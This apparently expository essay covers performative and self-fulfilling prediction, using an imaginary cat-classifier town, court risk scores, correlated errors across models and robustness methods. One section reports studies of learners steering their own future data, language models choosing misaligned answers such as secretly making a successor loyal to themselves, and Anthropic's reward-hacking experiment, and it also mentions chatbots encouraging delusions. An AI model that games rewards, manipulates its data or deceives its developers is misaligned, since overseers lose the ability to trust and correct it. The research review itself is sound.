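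A better scoring rule can help only partly. For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a suitable rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as its designer wants. But such a rule must penalize the same error far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, so a program trained with it might forecast badly where the penalties are small. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can remove the error entirely. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, but he does so in his own model, which includes audits. Boeken and colleagues more recently proved an impossibility result that holds even when the forecaster has enough information for a correct forecast to exist.

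### Would a trained program discover this?

The theorems describe the best forecasts for someone who knows how the world will react, but they don't show that ordinary training would produce a program that makes them.

John_Maxwell argued that an AI system would not, by default, make its own predictions true. He wrote that a program has no access to a prediction before making it and no special awareness of itself, so it would treat its own forecasts like anything else in the world. A commenter, evhub, disagreed because he thought that training favours simple models, and that the simplest model would use the same machinery to make predictions and to represent itself.

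Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, thought the answer depended on the data. If a program's forecasts affect the cases that developers later use to evaluate it, training will tend to keep versions whose forecasts come true. If developers train it only on data its forecasts can't affect and then stop training, he agreed that it probably wouldn't learn to make its forecasts come true. This distinction seems right, but it is conjecture, since the discussion contains no experiments.

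#### Experiments with small learners

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, used very small programs to test when a program will change its own future data to improve its score, even though its designers intended it only to do well on the current round.

In one test, the program forecasts two random numbers in every round. Both average zero, so zero is the best forecast for each. But if the program forecasts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. The program can therefore accept a larger error in one round in return for a smaller one in the next.

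Programs with ordinary training almost never learned to make a deliberately wrong forecast that would make later ones easier, because each adjustment reduced only the current error. The researchers then added population-based training without changing the scoring rule. In this method, many copies of a program learn side by side, and at regular intervals the copies with the worst scores are replaced with copies of the best. Programs that had made their own later forecasts easier now tended to be kept, and with large populations the programs often learned to make the deliberately wrong forecast.

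A second test used a game in which a program that cooperates loses half a point in the current round and gains a full point in the next. The program was supposed to maximize only its score in the current round, so it should never have cooperated. Again, ordinary training usually gave the intended result and population-based training often didn't. But Q-learning, a common learning method, failed even without selection among copies. In three of five runs, the program kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so when it cooperated, it tended to receive the reward for having cooperated a round earlier, and Q-learning attributed that reward to the current move.

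The researchers also built a simulated news site. Its program predicts which type of article each visitor will click on and puts that type at the top. Seeing an article makes visitors more interested in its topic, and visitors who dislike the top article come back less often. With population-based training, the predictions became accurate sooner, but the audience and its interests also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of one type of visitor.

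Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving each program to a different copy of its environment after every step, so it would not benefit from its own changes. This largely worked in the two simple tests but not on the news site.

In each of these toy experiments, the researchers gave the program a way to change the data. The results show that a change in the training method can be enough to make a program use it, but they don't show how often this happens in real products. A company makes a similar selection when it tries several versions of a recommendation program on real users and keeps the one with the most accurate predictions, but the paper didn't study any such company.

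People's reactions can also make predictions less accurate. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that the more aggressively an AI system exploits patterns in past data, the faster people and other programs will adapt and break those patterns.

#### How this differs from the cat story

The simulated news site resembles the cat town because its program becomes more accurate as the audience becomes less varied. In both cases, part of the improvement comes from steering. But the news site's audience becomes less varied because some visitors leave and others change their interests, so the program doesn't have to reject anyone or put a visitor in the wrong category.

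The bank forecast is less like the cat story, because a rejected Sphynx is still a cat, whereas a published forecast of 90 percent is correct once people have read it. Someone could see the harm only by knowing that a forecast of 10 percent would also have been correct.

### Language models that learn from text about AI

A language model's prediction can come true without anyone reading it first. If developers tell the model that it is an AI assistant, it predicts what an AI assistant would plausibly do, and that prediction becomes the assistant's behavior. If most of the AI systems described in its training text deceive their makers, the model might do the same. Alex Turner called this "self-fulfilling misalignment" in 2025. Researchers call an AI system misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend, for example by deceiving them or resisting being switched off.

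Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training language models from scratch on different mixtures of text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They trained it on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text in a stage called midtraining.

One model received the ordinary text. For another, the researchers used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, which took out 9.3 percent of the web text. Other models received the ordinary text plus artificial documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots, in which an AI system faces a serious decision. Some of these models received documents in which the AI makes the aligned choice, and others received documents in which it makes the misaligned one. The artificial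 documents made up about 1 percent of the text when added throughout training. The researchers also tried adding them only during midtraining, or only in a short extra stage at the end.

The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned answer, so a model that guessed at random would choose the misaligned answer 50 percent of the time. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. This question is based on a passage from *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI. The researchers had written artificial documents to match the 2,671 questions based on articles and similar sources, but not the 1,503 based on textbooks.

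The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer. The last column gives results after post-training, in which developers train a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The prompts for that column included the sentence "You are an AI assistant."

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 39.6% | 41.0% |
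| Most discussion of AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 31.4% |
| Misaligned examples throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Misaligned examples in midtraining only | 67.2% | 59.8% | 46.8% |
| Misaligned examples at the very end | 73.5% | 67.9% | 47.5% |
| Aligned examples throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 12.4% |
| Aligned examples in midtraining only | 6.0% | 4.3% | 20.2% |
| Aligned examples at the very end | 0.9% | 0.6% | 14.4% |

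Before post-training, the models mostly moved towards the behaviour in the added documents, and the effect was larger when the documents came late. The increase from 44.7 to 50.8 percent is weak evidence by itself, because guessing would give about 50.8 percent. The same model also hardly changed on the textbook questions. The scores of 67.2 and 73.5 percent are much harder to explain by guessing.

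After post-training, the model that had seen misaligned examples throughout chose fewer misaligned answers than the ordinary model, the opposite of a self-fulfilling effect. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. The models that saw these examples late still scored about 6 points higher for misalignment than the ordinary model. This difference is modest, especially since the researchers trained only one model on each mixture and so couldn't measure how much the scores vary by chance.

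The aligned examples had a larger and more lasting effect, but they closely resembled the test. For each article question, the researchers had generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI system makes the aligned choice in a similar situation. The model also improved on the textbook questions, so it hadn't just memorised answers, though those questions cover the same kinds of danger. Fiction about kind and reliable AI companions helped far less, perhaps because the stories contained little about high-stakes decisions.

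The model trained without most discussion of AI provides the best evidence about the effect of text written by people. It chose the misaligned answer about 14 points less often than the ordinary model, and about 10 points less often after post-training. But the blocklist used to filter its training data removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI as well as frightening stories, so the comparison can't show that the stories caused the difference.

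### Does later training remove the effect?

Before this study appeared, the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about the future of AI, argued that the effect was probably small. The group was defending its own work, because critics had told it that stories about dangerous AI might help create such AI.

The group argues that post-training shapes a model's behaviour much more than the text the model reads first. Its main example is Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which mostly behaves like the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be and not like a robot from a film. The group also expects post-training to matter more as companies use a growing share of their computing power to train models to solve difficult problems. It thinks this training could itself teach a model to seek success or power, whatever the model had read about AI.

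The group also cites an experiment by Anthropic on reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in a test to get a high score instead of doing the task. Anthropic trained one version of Claude on invented documents describing how Claude often did this, and another on documents saying it never did. According to the AI Futures Project, the first version was more likely to cheat on a difficult task, but the tendency fell sharply after every kind of post-training that dealt with behaviour, though a slight increase remained in one case.

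Large differences between Tice and colleagues' models survived identical post-training, which contradicts the strongest form of this argument. But that post-training was fairly basic. It didn't include the reinforcement learning on difficult problems that the AI Futures Project expects to dominate, and its safety examples dealt mainly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than deception or power-seeking. A comparison in the same paper also gives the argument some support. OLMo-2 and OLMo-3, two models of similar size that other researchers had trained without the artificial documents, chose misaligned answers to the article questions 13.0 and 13.6 percent of the time, close to the 12.4 percent of the best model in the table. This shows that a model can reach a low score without these documents, but not that better post-training was the reason, because the OLMo models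 differ in many other ways.

A different objection, from a reader of the AI Futures Project's post, is that post-training can't cover every situation, and in an unfamiliar one a model may fall back on characters from the text it was first trained on. The reader suggested that chatbots that encourage people's delusions are imitating flatterers from literature. This is plausible, but the chatbots could also have learned to agree with users from post-training that rewarded agreeable answers. The multiple-choice questions in *Alignment Pretraining* can't settle this, because they don't test how a model behaves during a long conversation or while carrying out a task.

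No experiment described here followed the complete loop, which would require letting a model misbehave, collecting what people wrote about it, training the next model on that text and checking whether that model misbehaved more. *Alignment Pretraining* tests only the step from text to behaviour. As the AI Futures Project points out, a single new story would probably make little difference because it would be a tiny part of the training text.

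In the step that Tice and colleagues did test, the model changes to fit descriptions of AI, whereas in the cat story the town's cats change to fit the program. This step also doesn't depend on rejecting rare cases. The model might imitate the most common kind of AI system even if its training text included every kind that people have ever described.

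## When is it acceptable to change the world to suit a model?

People often change their surroundings so that a simple machine can work in them, and most of these changes cause little controversy. A supermarket scanner can identify a tin of soup without recognising its shape, because the manufacturer has printed a barcode on it. A crane can lift a shipping container whatever is inside, because shipping companies agreed on a few standard sizes and on corner fittings that every crane can grip. Many cars stay in their lane with the help of a camera that finds the painted lines on the road.

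A barcode is a proxy, like fur in the cat story, because the scanner detects a number that goes with soup rather than the soup itself. But manufacturers deliberately created this link and maintain it. The number also contains a check against misreading. In a standard American 12-digit barcode, three times the sum of the digits in odd positions, plus the sum of the digits in even positions, is always a multiple of ten. For 036000291452, this is 3 × 14 + 18 = 60. If the scanner misreads one digit, the total is no longer a multiple of ten, and the cashier has to scan the tin again.

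### Building an envelope around a machine

The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls this practice "enveloping". In robotics, an envelope is the space within which a robot can work. Floridi's book *The Fourth Revolution* (2014) gives the dishwasher as one example. Engineers built a closed box with racks and water jets, in which a very simple machine can do the job, instead of a robot that stands at the sink and washes plates as a person would.

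An ordinary way to get any formal system to work is to make its surroundings more regular. A chemist whose procedure fails with impure ingredients can buy purer ones instead of rewriting the procedure. Plant breeders have developed crops so uniform that farmers can give a whole field the same treatment.

Enveloping is easiest to justify when it harms nobody and exceptions are easy to handle. If an apple has no barcode, the cashier types in a code. If a tin has the wrong barcode, the till displays the wrong product and the customer may well notice. When snow covers the lane markings, the driver steers. In the cat story, however, the Sphynx owner has no easy way round the program, and the clinic's records don't show the program's mistake.

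Even successful standards can harm people. Containers made shipping much cheaper, but they also eliminated much of the work of loading ships by hand. Under a 1960 agreement, employers on the American Pacific coast gained more freedom to introduce machinery, and in return paid into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed wages. The fund covered only fully registered dockworkers. The German spruce plantations are a worse precedent, because they deprived villagers of grazing and firewood.

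Floridi himself has doubts about where enveloping leads. He compares people and their machines to a married couple in which the flexible partner ends up making all the adjustments because the other is rigid.

### The cost to the misclassified

A change can save a town time overall and still be unfair. Suppose the cat program saves the owners of the town's 980 furred cats one minute each at the front desk but delays the 20 Sphynx owners by half an hour each. The town saves 380 minutes overall, but the Sphynx owners lose 600 minutes so that everyone else can save 980. If the receptionist could overrule the program in two minutes, the Sphynx owners would lose only 40 minutes in total. The case against the program therefore depends heavily on how easily people can bypass it.

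Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a bank whose fraud-detection model helps it avoid some fraud but also leads it to refuse accounts to honest applicants. They also warn that the standard methods for handling performative predictions can let larger groups overshadow smaller ones. Retraining a model until it is stable, for instance, might only lead to a stable state that suits the majority.

### Who chose the change?

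The cat company wanted an accurate program and the clinics wanted shorter queues, but nobody in the town decided that it should have fewer Sphynxes. Employers and unions could at least bargain over the shipping container, because they could see how it would affect dock jobs.

Modellers could choose a model's effects deliberately, but philosophers disagree about whether they should. In *Performative Power in Science*, van Basshuysen discusses Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard's argument that changing the world is never a legitimate purpose for a scientific model. In their view, a model should help the public and its representatives weigh the costs and benefits of a policy. Scientists who build one to produce a certain outcome have already decided which outcome is desirable, without the authority to do so. *Performative Paternalism* discusses the related worry that such models impose the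 modellers' own values on society.

But a modeller who cares only about accuracy also affects what happens. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024) summarises two ways of dealing with this, which the philosopher Donal Khosrowi distinguished. "Mitigation" aims for stable and accurate predictions that allow for the model's own effects. "Appraisal" counts those effects as part of the model's merit, for example the lives saved when people react to a pandemic forecast. Appraisal requires someone to weigh public health against individual freedom, which is a moral choice. The paper argues that a focus on accuracy alone isn't neutral and can harm the people the model is about, even though mitigation seems to avoid the moral choice. The cat town supports this argument, since a company that minimised performative risk there would choose the fur rule and lose the hairless cats.

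Winsberg and Harvard's objection is strong against scientists who secretly steer people. It is a weaker defence of models that steer people by accident, because the public has no more say over accidental effects than over secret ones.

### A record without visible mistakes

King and Mertens (2023) point out in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* that it is hard to find fault with a true prediction, and even harder with a long run of them. Unlike a wrong barcode, which leads to a complaint and a correction, a self-fulfilling prediction produces no error signal, so the people responsible for it are seldom asked to explain themselves.

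A self-defeating prediction can do good and still damage the credibility of the people who made it. Fybish and Susnjak mention that when a pandemic forecast leads people to take effective precautions, the public may conclude the forecasters were wrong and trust them less next time.

### The duties of those who build and use predictive systems

*We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen, 2025) argues that a system that shapes outcomes creates new responsibilities for its developers, the institutions that deploy it, regulators and policy-makers. It says that researchers on the ethics of algorithms have paid much attention to bias and discrimination but little to how systems shape outcomes. Either problem can occur without the other. For example, a bank's model could be equally accurate for every group and still cause some of the defaults it predicts.

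Two of the three philosophers had worked out the argument in detail for criminal courts in *Making a Murderer* (Khosrowi and van Basshuysen, 2023), which discusses software that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. They imagine Terrell, an 18-year-old with no criminal record, arrested for a drug offence. The software rates him as high risk, so the judge rules out probation and sends him to prison for five years. Another prisoner extorts money from him, and he joins a gang for protection. Within six months of his release, he kills a man for the gang. The software's prediction was correct, but if the judge had given him probation, he would not have joined the gang.

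For a risk score to help bring about the crime it predicts, the score has to affect the sentence, and prison has to make a further crime more likely. As evidence that scores can affect sentences, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen cite the American case of Eric Loomis, whom prosecutors accused of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. The judge gave the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and his risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial program, as reasons for refusing probation. When Loomis asked the court to reconsider, it replied that it had used the scores only to corroborate its findings and would have passed the same sentence without considering them. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen think the court should instead have asked whether it would have passed the same sentence if the scores had been low. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores as one factor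 among many.

The argument for the second link relies on studies that found more reoffending among people who went to prison than among otherwise similar people who did not. These studies are weaker evidence than an experiment, because judges may send someone to prison for a reason that never enters the records, such as his attitude in court, and this could also be a sign that he will reoffend.

#### Blue hair and two kinds of risk

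*Making a Murderer* uses blue hair to show how a meaningless feature can become a good predictor. Suppose judges wrongly believe that defendants with blue hair are dangerous, so they imprison 80 percent of them and 20 percent of other defendants. Suppose also that half of prisoners reoffend after release, compared with 30 percent of people on probation, whatever their hair colour.

| | Blue hair | Other hair |
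|---|---|---|
| Reoffend after prison | 50% | 50% |
| Reoffend after probation | 30% | 30% |
| Share sent to prison | 80% | 20% |
| Reoffend overall | 46% | 34% |

A developer who trains a program on these records will find that blue hair predicts crime. The program's predictions will pass a test on new records from the same courts, because the judges have made their old belief true on average by acting on it. Comparing prisoners only with other prisoners would show that hair colour makes no difference. Membership of a violent extremist group, by contrast, might still predict reoffending among prisoners.

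Khosrowi and van Basshuysen therefore want developers to provide conditional predictions, with one risk estimate for each possible sentence. Terrell's report might give his risk as 60 percent after prison and 20 percent on probation, instead of just "high risk". The judge would then see that her own decision could create much of the risk, and Terrell's lawyer could use the two figures to challenge the sentence. Developers who fail to separate the two kinds of risk should be accountable for the resulting harm. The paper calls the general requirement "explainability-in-context", which means that the people involved should understand how a system affects its surroundings as well as how it calculates a score. Van Amsterdam and colleagues similarly argue that evaluation in medicine should focus on treatment decisions and patient outcomes.

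The two figures are hard to get right. In the blue-hair example, judges decide whom to imprison by a feature that has no other connection with crime, so the gap between 50 and 30 percent is the true effect of prison. If real judges tend to imprison people who were already more likely to reoffend, the same gap would overstate it. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen acknowledge that their method is crude and that developers would need better ones.

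They also consider the objection that such a high standard would make the software too expensive and deprive courts of its benefits. They reply that courts may use the software before it meets the standard. A judge without software can also imprison someone on a hunch that prison then makes true, and her hunch is harder to inspect than a program. This is a fair point about judges, but it weakens the proposed duty considerably. The paper concludes that developers and users are currently violating their duties, but it doesn't say how long they may continue.

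### When every institution makes the same mistake

If one clinic turns away a Sphynx owner, she can drive to another, unless it uses the same program. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman (2022) centre their argument about arbitrary decisions on this point in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*. Suppose an employer's software rejects a qualified applicant because of a meaningless pattern in her CV. They argue that the arbitrariness alone doesn't usually make this a serious moral wrong, because employers have never owed every applicant a well-reasoned decision and she can apply elsewhere. But if every employer in her field uses the same software, the same pattern shuts her out of the whole field, and nobody can give her a good reason for it.

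Average accuracy doesn't reflect this difference. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10 percent of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, a qualified applicant who applies to all ten will be rejected once on average, and the chance that all ten reject her is one in ten billion. If all ten use the same program, the average is still one rejection, but one qualified applicant in ten is rejected by every employer.

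An employer might object that its conduct is the same whether or not competitors buy the same product, so their purchases can't make it wrong. This seems right about blame for a single rejection, but it doesn't show that the overall arrangement is acceptable. An employer that knows the rest of its industry uses the same program can also foresee the effect of adding another copy.

#### How often do different systems fail together?

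Different companies' programs also tend to fail on the same cases. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, studied commercial services that classify text, images and speech. Across 11 datasets, they found a clear tendency towards "systemic failure", in which every service gets the same case wrong. When a service improved, the improvement mostly helped people whom a competitor already classified correctly, and seldom helped those whom every service had misclassified.

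Such results are usually compared with what would happen if the services' errors were unrelated. Three services that each make mistakes in 10 percent of cases would then all fail together in 0.1 percent. But they could fail together more often without sharing any code or training data, because some cases are hard. If a fifth of the cases are hard, and each service independently gets half of those wrong and none of the others, each still has an error rate of 10 percent, but all three fail together in 2.5 percent of cases. The cause makes no difference to a person whom all three services reject, but it affects the remedy, because buying from a wider range of companies can help with shared code but not with cases that are hard for every service.

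The services in that study are now several years old, but there is similar evidence about language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same design made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed.

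Some of this agreement may be harmless. If a test's official answer is wrong, the best models will all give the right one and be marked wrong. Some wrong answers are also more plausible than others. Still, the result casts doubt on whether ten employers would protect applicants by buying ten different language models, especially if they all choose from the most accurate.

### How far can one company steer a population?

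A program can be wrong about many cases and change very little if few people act on its output. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure of a company's ability to change people's behaviour or circumstances, called performative power. For each action *f* that the company could take, such as deploying a new model, it compares each person's data without the action, *z*(*u*), with the same person's data after it, *z*<sub>*f*</sub>(*u*). The company's performative power is the largest average difference that any of its available actions could cause:

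P = max<sub>*f*</sub> average<sub>*u*</sub> E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*<sub>*f*</sub>(*u*))]

Here *u* is a person, dist is the investigator's chosen measure of difference, and E averages over chance. Suppose a town has 40 cat breeders, and dist is 1 if a breeder gives up her breed and 0 otherwise. If the software company switched from the shape rule to the fur rule, 6 breeders would give up Sphynxes. The average difference would be 6/40 = 0.15, so the company's performative power is at least 0.15. It could be higher, because another action might affect more breeders.

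A company's performative power also limits how much it can gain by steering. A company without this power can only learn to predict the world as it is, much as a small farmer has to accept the market price of wheat.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use a thought experiment about Google Search and a price-comparison website to show how an investigator might estimate a firm's power. In online experiments, moving the top search result down reduced its traffic by as much as 66 percent. They assume that the effect in second place is a fifth smaller, or about 53 percent, and cautiously use this lower figure for both places. They also assume that 80 percent of the site's visitors come from Google, and that 70 percent of those arrive while the site is in one of the top two places. Google could then influence 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30 percent, of the site's traffic. This result is more an illustration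 of the method than a measurement of Google's power, because only the 66 percent comes from an experiment. The 80 percent is close to the European Commission's figure of up to 82 percent for 2012, and the 70 percent is a supposition.

#### Ten small companies with the same rule

Competition can reduce performative power. In a simple economic model that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss, a monopoly has the most, while two companies with interchangeable services have none, because users can switch between them.

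This result is less reassuring if the competitors make the same mistakes. Suppose ten companies each supply a tenth of the vets and registries in the cat town, and all of them use the fur rule. Each company has little power over the cats, but together they make the hairless ones disappear. In the population model from the section on retraining, the town's 50 hairless cats become 24 in the next generation. If one company switched to the shape rule, there would be about 28. Eight of the ten would have to switch before the number of hairless cats started to grow.

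Van Basshuysen names both situations, although he applies the terms to scientific models and forecasts. A "monopoly" is one influential model that rests on poor evidence, and a "tyranny of the majority" is a set of similar models that are influential together. His example of both is a 2010 finding by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff that countries with public debt above 90 percent of GDP had negative economic growth. Governments used it to justify spending cuts, and other economists published results that agreed with it. In 2013, Thomas Herndon and his colleagues found a spreadsheet error and other flaws in the original paper.

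Van Basshuysen thinks it is acceptable for a model to have great influence if its quality is equally high. He doesn't offer a test of quality, and a classifier's quality depends on which measure people use. For example, the fur rule looks excellent by average accuracy but useless by worst-group accuracy.

He also argues that scientists should answer for the quality of their models and try to avoid very harmful effects, but that a democratic society should share responsibility for how much influence the models have. For example, none of the ten cat companies can stop the decline alone by changing its own program, but a regulator or a veterinary association could set a rule for all of them. This is a practical reason to include regulators and policy-makers among those with duties, as Khosrowi and colleagues do.

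### The Dutch rules on hairless cats

A government can also reduce the number of hairless cats deliberately. Since 1 January 2026, the Netherlands has banned keeping or showing hairless cats and cats with folded ears. An owner whose cat had a microchip before that date may keep it for the rest of its life. The country already had a general rule against breeding animals with harmful traits.

The government's reasons concern the animals' welfare. A cat without a coat loses heat quickly and can get sunburnt, and its whiskers, which cats use to feel their way around, are often missing or broken.

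Breeders and their supporters reply that nobody should judge a pet by whether it could live in the wild. Domestic cats have lived with people for thousands of years, and a Sphynx in a heated home doesn't need to survive a winter outdoors. Breeders also dispute the medical evidence. Mice without a working copy of *KRT71*, the gene altered in Sphynxes, lose and regrow their fur but have normal immune systems. Sphynxes that go unwashed for a long time carry more yeast on their skin than most cats, but the cats in the study that breeders cite were healthy. Nobody has studied how much whiskers matter to a well-kept indoor cat.

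The mouse study helps ease worries about immunity but not about cold or sunburn. The lack of research on whiskers supports neither side. Breeders also accept that a Sphynx needs a bath every week or two to keep its skin from becoming oily, which is a burden for the owner, and for the cat too if it dislikes water. Comparing Sphynxes with their furred littermates in the same homes could provide better evidence, since they would share most of their genes and their care.

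The Dutch rules differ from the cat story in ways that affect whether the change is acceptable, regardless of who is right about the cats' health.

| | The cat story | The Dutch rules |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Quicker paperwork, with the loss of Sphynxes as a side effect | Fewer hairless cats, to prevent suffering |
| Openness | Nobody announces a policy, because nobody has one | A published ban with stated reasons, after a public consultation |
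| Appeal | The owner can argue with a receptionist who can't change the program | Opponents can go to court or lobby politicians |
| Reversibility | A software update is easy, but someone has to notice the problem first | The government can repeal the ban, and breeders abroad still have the cats |

The Dutch ban is much harsher than anything in the story. The imaginary owner faces extra paperwork and higher costs, while a Dutch family isn't allowed to get a Sphynx kitten at all. But Dutch breeders know which claims about skin, warmth and whiskers they need to refute, and refuting them would weaken the case for the ban. Owners in the imaginary town can't challenge the program's effects this way, because nobody there has claimed that Sphynxes should be rare.

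The two also share a side effect, because a classifier that relies on fur will make fewer mistakes in the Netherlands as hairless cats become rarer there.

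## How can the loop be kept from closing?

The cat company could train its program to recognise Sphynxes, which would remove most of the errors. The clinics could also change their procedures so that a Sphynx gets its feline record even when the program rejects it.

### Finding the groups that a classifier fails on

Developers can't help hairless cats until someone notices that the program rejects them. Most photo collections have no notes on features such as coat type, so researchers have written programs that search for blind spots without such notes. A blind spot is a set of images that share something a person can name, such as "zebras with people", and that the classifier handles much worse than other images.

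*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) describes PlaneSpot, a program that searches for groups of photos a classifier often gets wrong. The classifier represents each photo in a category as a long list of numbers. PlaneSpot compresses each list to two numbers, so that photos the classifier treats alike lie close together on a flat map. It then adds the classifier's confidence in the correct label, groups the photos into clusters, and ranks each cluster by its error rate times its number of errors. A cluster of 50 hairless cats, all misclassified, would score 50, while a cluster of 400 cats under blankets with 40 errors would score 4. A person looks at the top clusters and tries to say what the photos in each have in common.

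To test such programs, Plumb and colleagues trained 100 classifiers to detect a square in simple generated pictures. They planted one to three blind spots in each by mislabelling certain kinds of training picture. PlaneSpot found 88 percent of the planted blind spots, and three older programs found between 43 and 79 percent. On ordinary photographs, PlaneSpot found 48 percent and the others between 9 and 38 percent, even though the researchers used a looser standard for success. Most of the programs also did worse on narrowly defined blind spots. Hairless cats make up only half a percent of the company's photos, so a search that found nothing would be weak evidence that the company's classifier has no blind spots.

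A search can also exaggerate a problem, because it looks for errors. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90 percent of photos of zebras with people. If the search returns only the other 10 percent, the classifier will seem to fail on the whole group. Developers can avoid this mistake by collecting new photos of the suspected group and measuring accuracy on those.

### Giving rare cases more weight

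Once developers know which group is failing, they can make its errors count for more in training, which researchers call reweighting. In the 10,000-photo example, the fur rule misclassifies 50 photos, all of hairless cats. The shape rule misclassifies 200, only one of which shows a hairless cat. If each error on a hairless cat counts *w* times, the shape rule has the lower total when

50*w* > 199 + *w*

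This is true when *w* is more than about 4.06. With a weight of 5, the totals are 250 for the fur rule and 204 for the shape rule.

Developers can get the same effect on average by showing the program the rare photos more often. They can also discard photos from the larger groups until all groups are the same size, but here that would leave only 150 of the 10,000 photos.

A weight that works today may fail after the population changes. A weight of 5 is too low once fewer than 41 of the 10,000 photos show hairless cats. After three generations of the fur rule, only 6 do, and the company would need a weight of about 34.

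Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, avoids the need to choose a fixed weight. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, write its goal as

min<sub>*f*</sub> max<sub>*q*</sub> Σ<sub>*g*</sub> *q*<sub>*g*</sub> *L*<sub>*g*</sub>(*f*)

Here *f* is the model, *L*<sub>*g*</sub>(*f*) is its average loss on group *g*, and the weights *q*<sub>*g*</sub> add up to 1. The maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss, so the best model is the one with the lowest loss on its worst group. In practice, training raises the weight of groups that currently have high losses, adjusts the model a little, and repeats. Because group DRO compares averages within groups, the number of hairless cats doesn't matter as long as there are some. The fur rule has an error rate of 100 percent on its worst group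 and the shape rule has 2 percent, so group DRO selects the shape rule.

Group DRO requires someone to record the group of every training photo. Large networks can also memorise all their training photos, which leaves almost no loss on any group, so the group weights have little effect. Sagawa and colleagues, who introduced the method, found that it needed stronger measures against memorising than ordinary training does.

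Other methods need group labels for fewer photos. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts methods by whether they need these labels for all the training photos, only for a smaller set used to choose settings, or for none. A method called Just Train Twice needs them only for the smaller set. It trains one classifier, finds the photos that classifier gets wrong, and gives those photos more weight when training a second.

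### Retraining only the last layer

A neural network computes many features of a picture, and its last layer produces the answer from a weighted sum of them. A network that relies on a shortcut may still have computed the features needed to answer without the shortcut.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on Waterbirds, the collection of birds on matched and mismatched backgrounds. They trained a network only on birds with matching backgrounds. The network correctly classified 38.4 percent of the ordinary test pictures in its worst group. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network got 94 percent right. It had learned to tell the birds apart, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

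The repair therefore replaces only the network's last layer. Developers train the network as usual, keep its features, and fit a new last layer on a small set of pictures in which every group is the same size. Fitting this layer can take only minutes, even for a large network.

In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why the method had seemed to work even with unbalanced pictures. They varied the smaller groups from 5 to 100 percent of the size of the larger ones, separately for the original training and for the retraining. Retraining helped substantially only when its pictures were better balanced than the original ones. The cat company would therefore have to collect pictures of Sphynxes, because retraining the last layer on another ordinary batch of photos would help little.

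Reweighting old features also has limits when the shortcut is a texture, such as fur. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on the repainted photos that Geirhos and Michaelis used. The network's shape bias rose from 21.4 to 34.0 percent, compared with 81.4 percent for a network trained entirely on repainted photos. Burgert and colleagues found faults in the shape-bias test, but the gap suggests that retraining the last layer can't fully replace learning new features.

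#### Newer methods

Newer methods change the features themselves. SCER, a method by Park, Kim and colleagues, compares a network's average representation of each group. The difference between waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land shows how the network represents backgrounds, and the difference between waterbirds and landbirds on the same background shows how it represents birds. SCER penalises the last layer for relying on the background difference and rewards it for relying on the bird difference.

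In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) start with networks trained to match pictures with captions. They paste each cut-out bird onto many random backgrounds and average a network's representations of the resulting images. Averaging keeps what the images share, the bird, and largely cancels out the differences between backgrounds. They then train the network to produce this averaged representation whatever the background.

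The table gives results on Waterbirds. According to *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), the usual training set of 4,795 pictures has only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land.

| Source | Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Ordinary training | 98.1% | 74.9% |
| | Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |
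| | New last layer | 94.2% | 92.9% |
| Park and colleagues (2025) | Ordinary training | 84.1% | 69.1% |
| | Group DRO | 88.8% | 78.6% |
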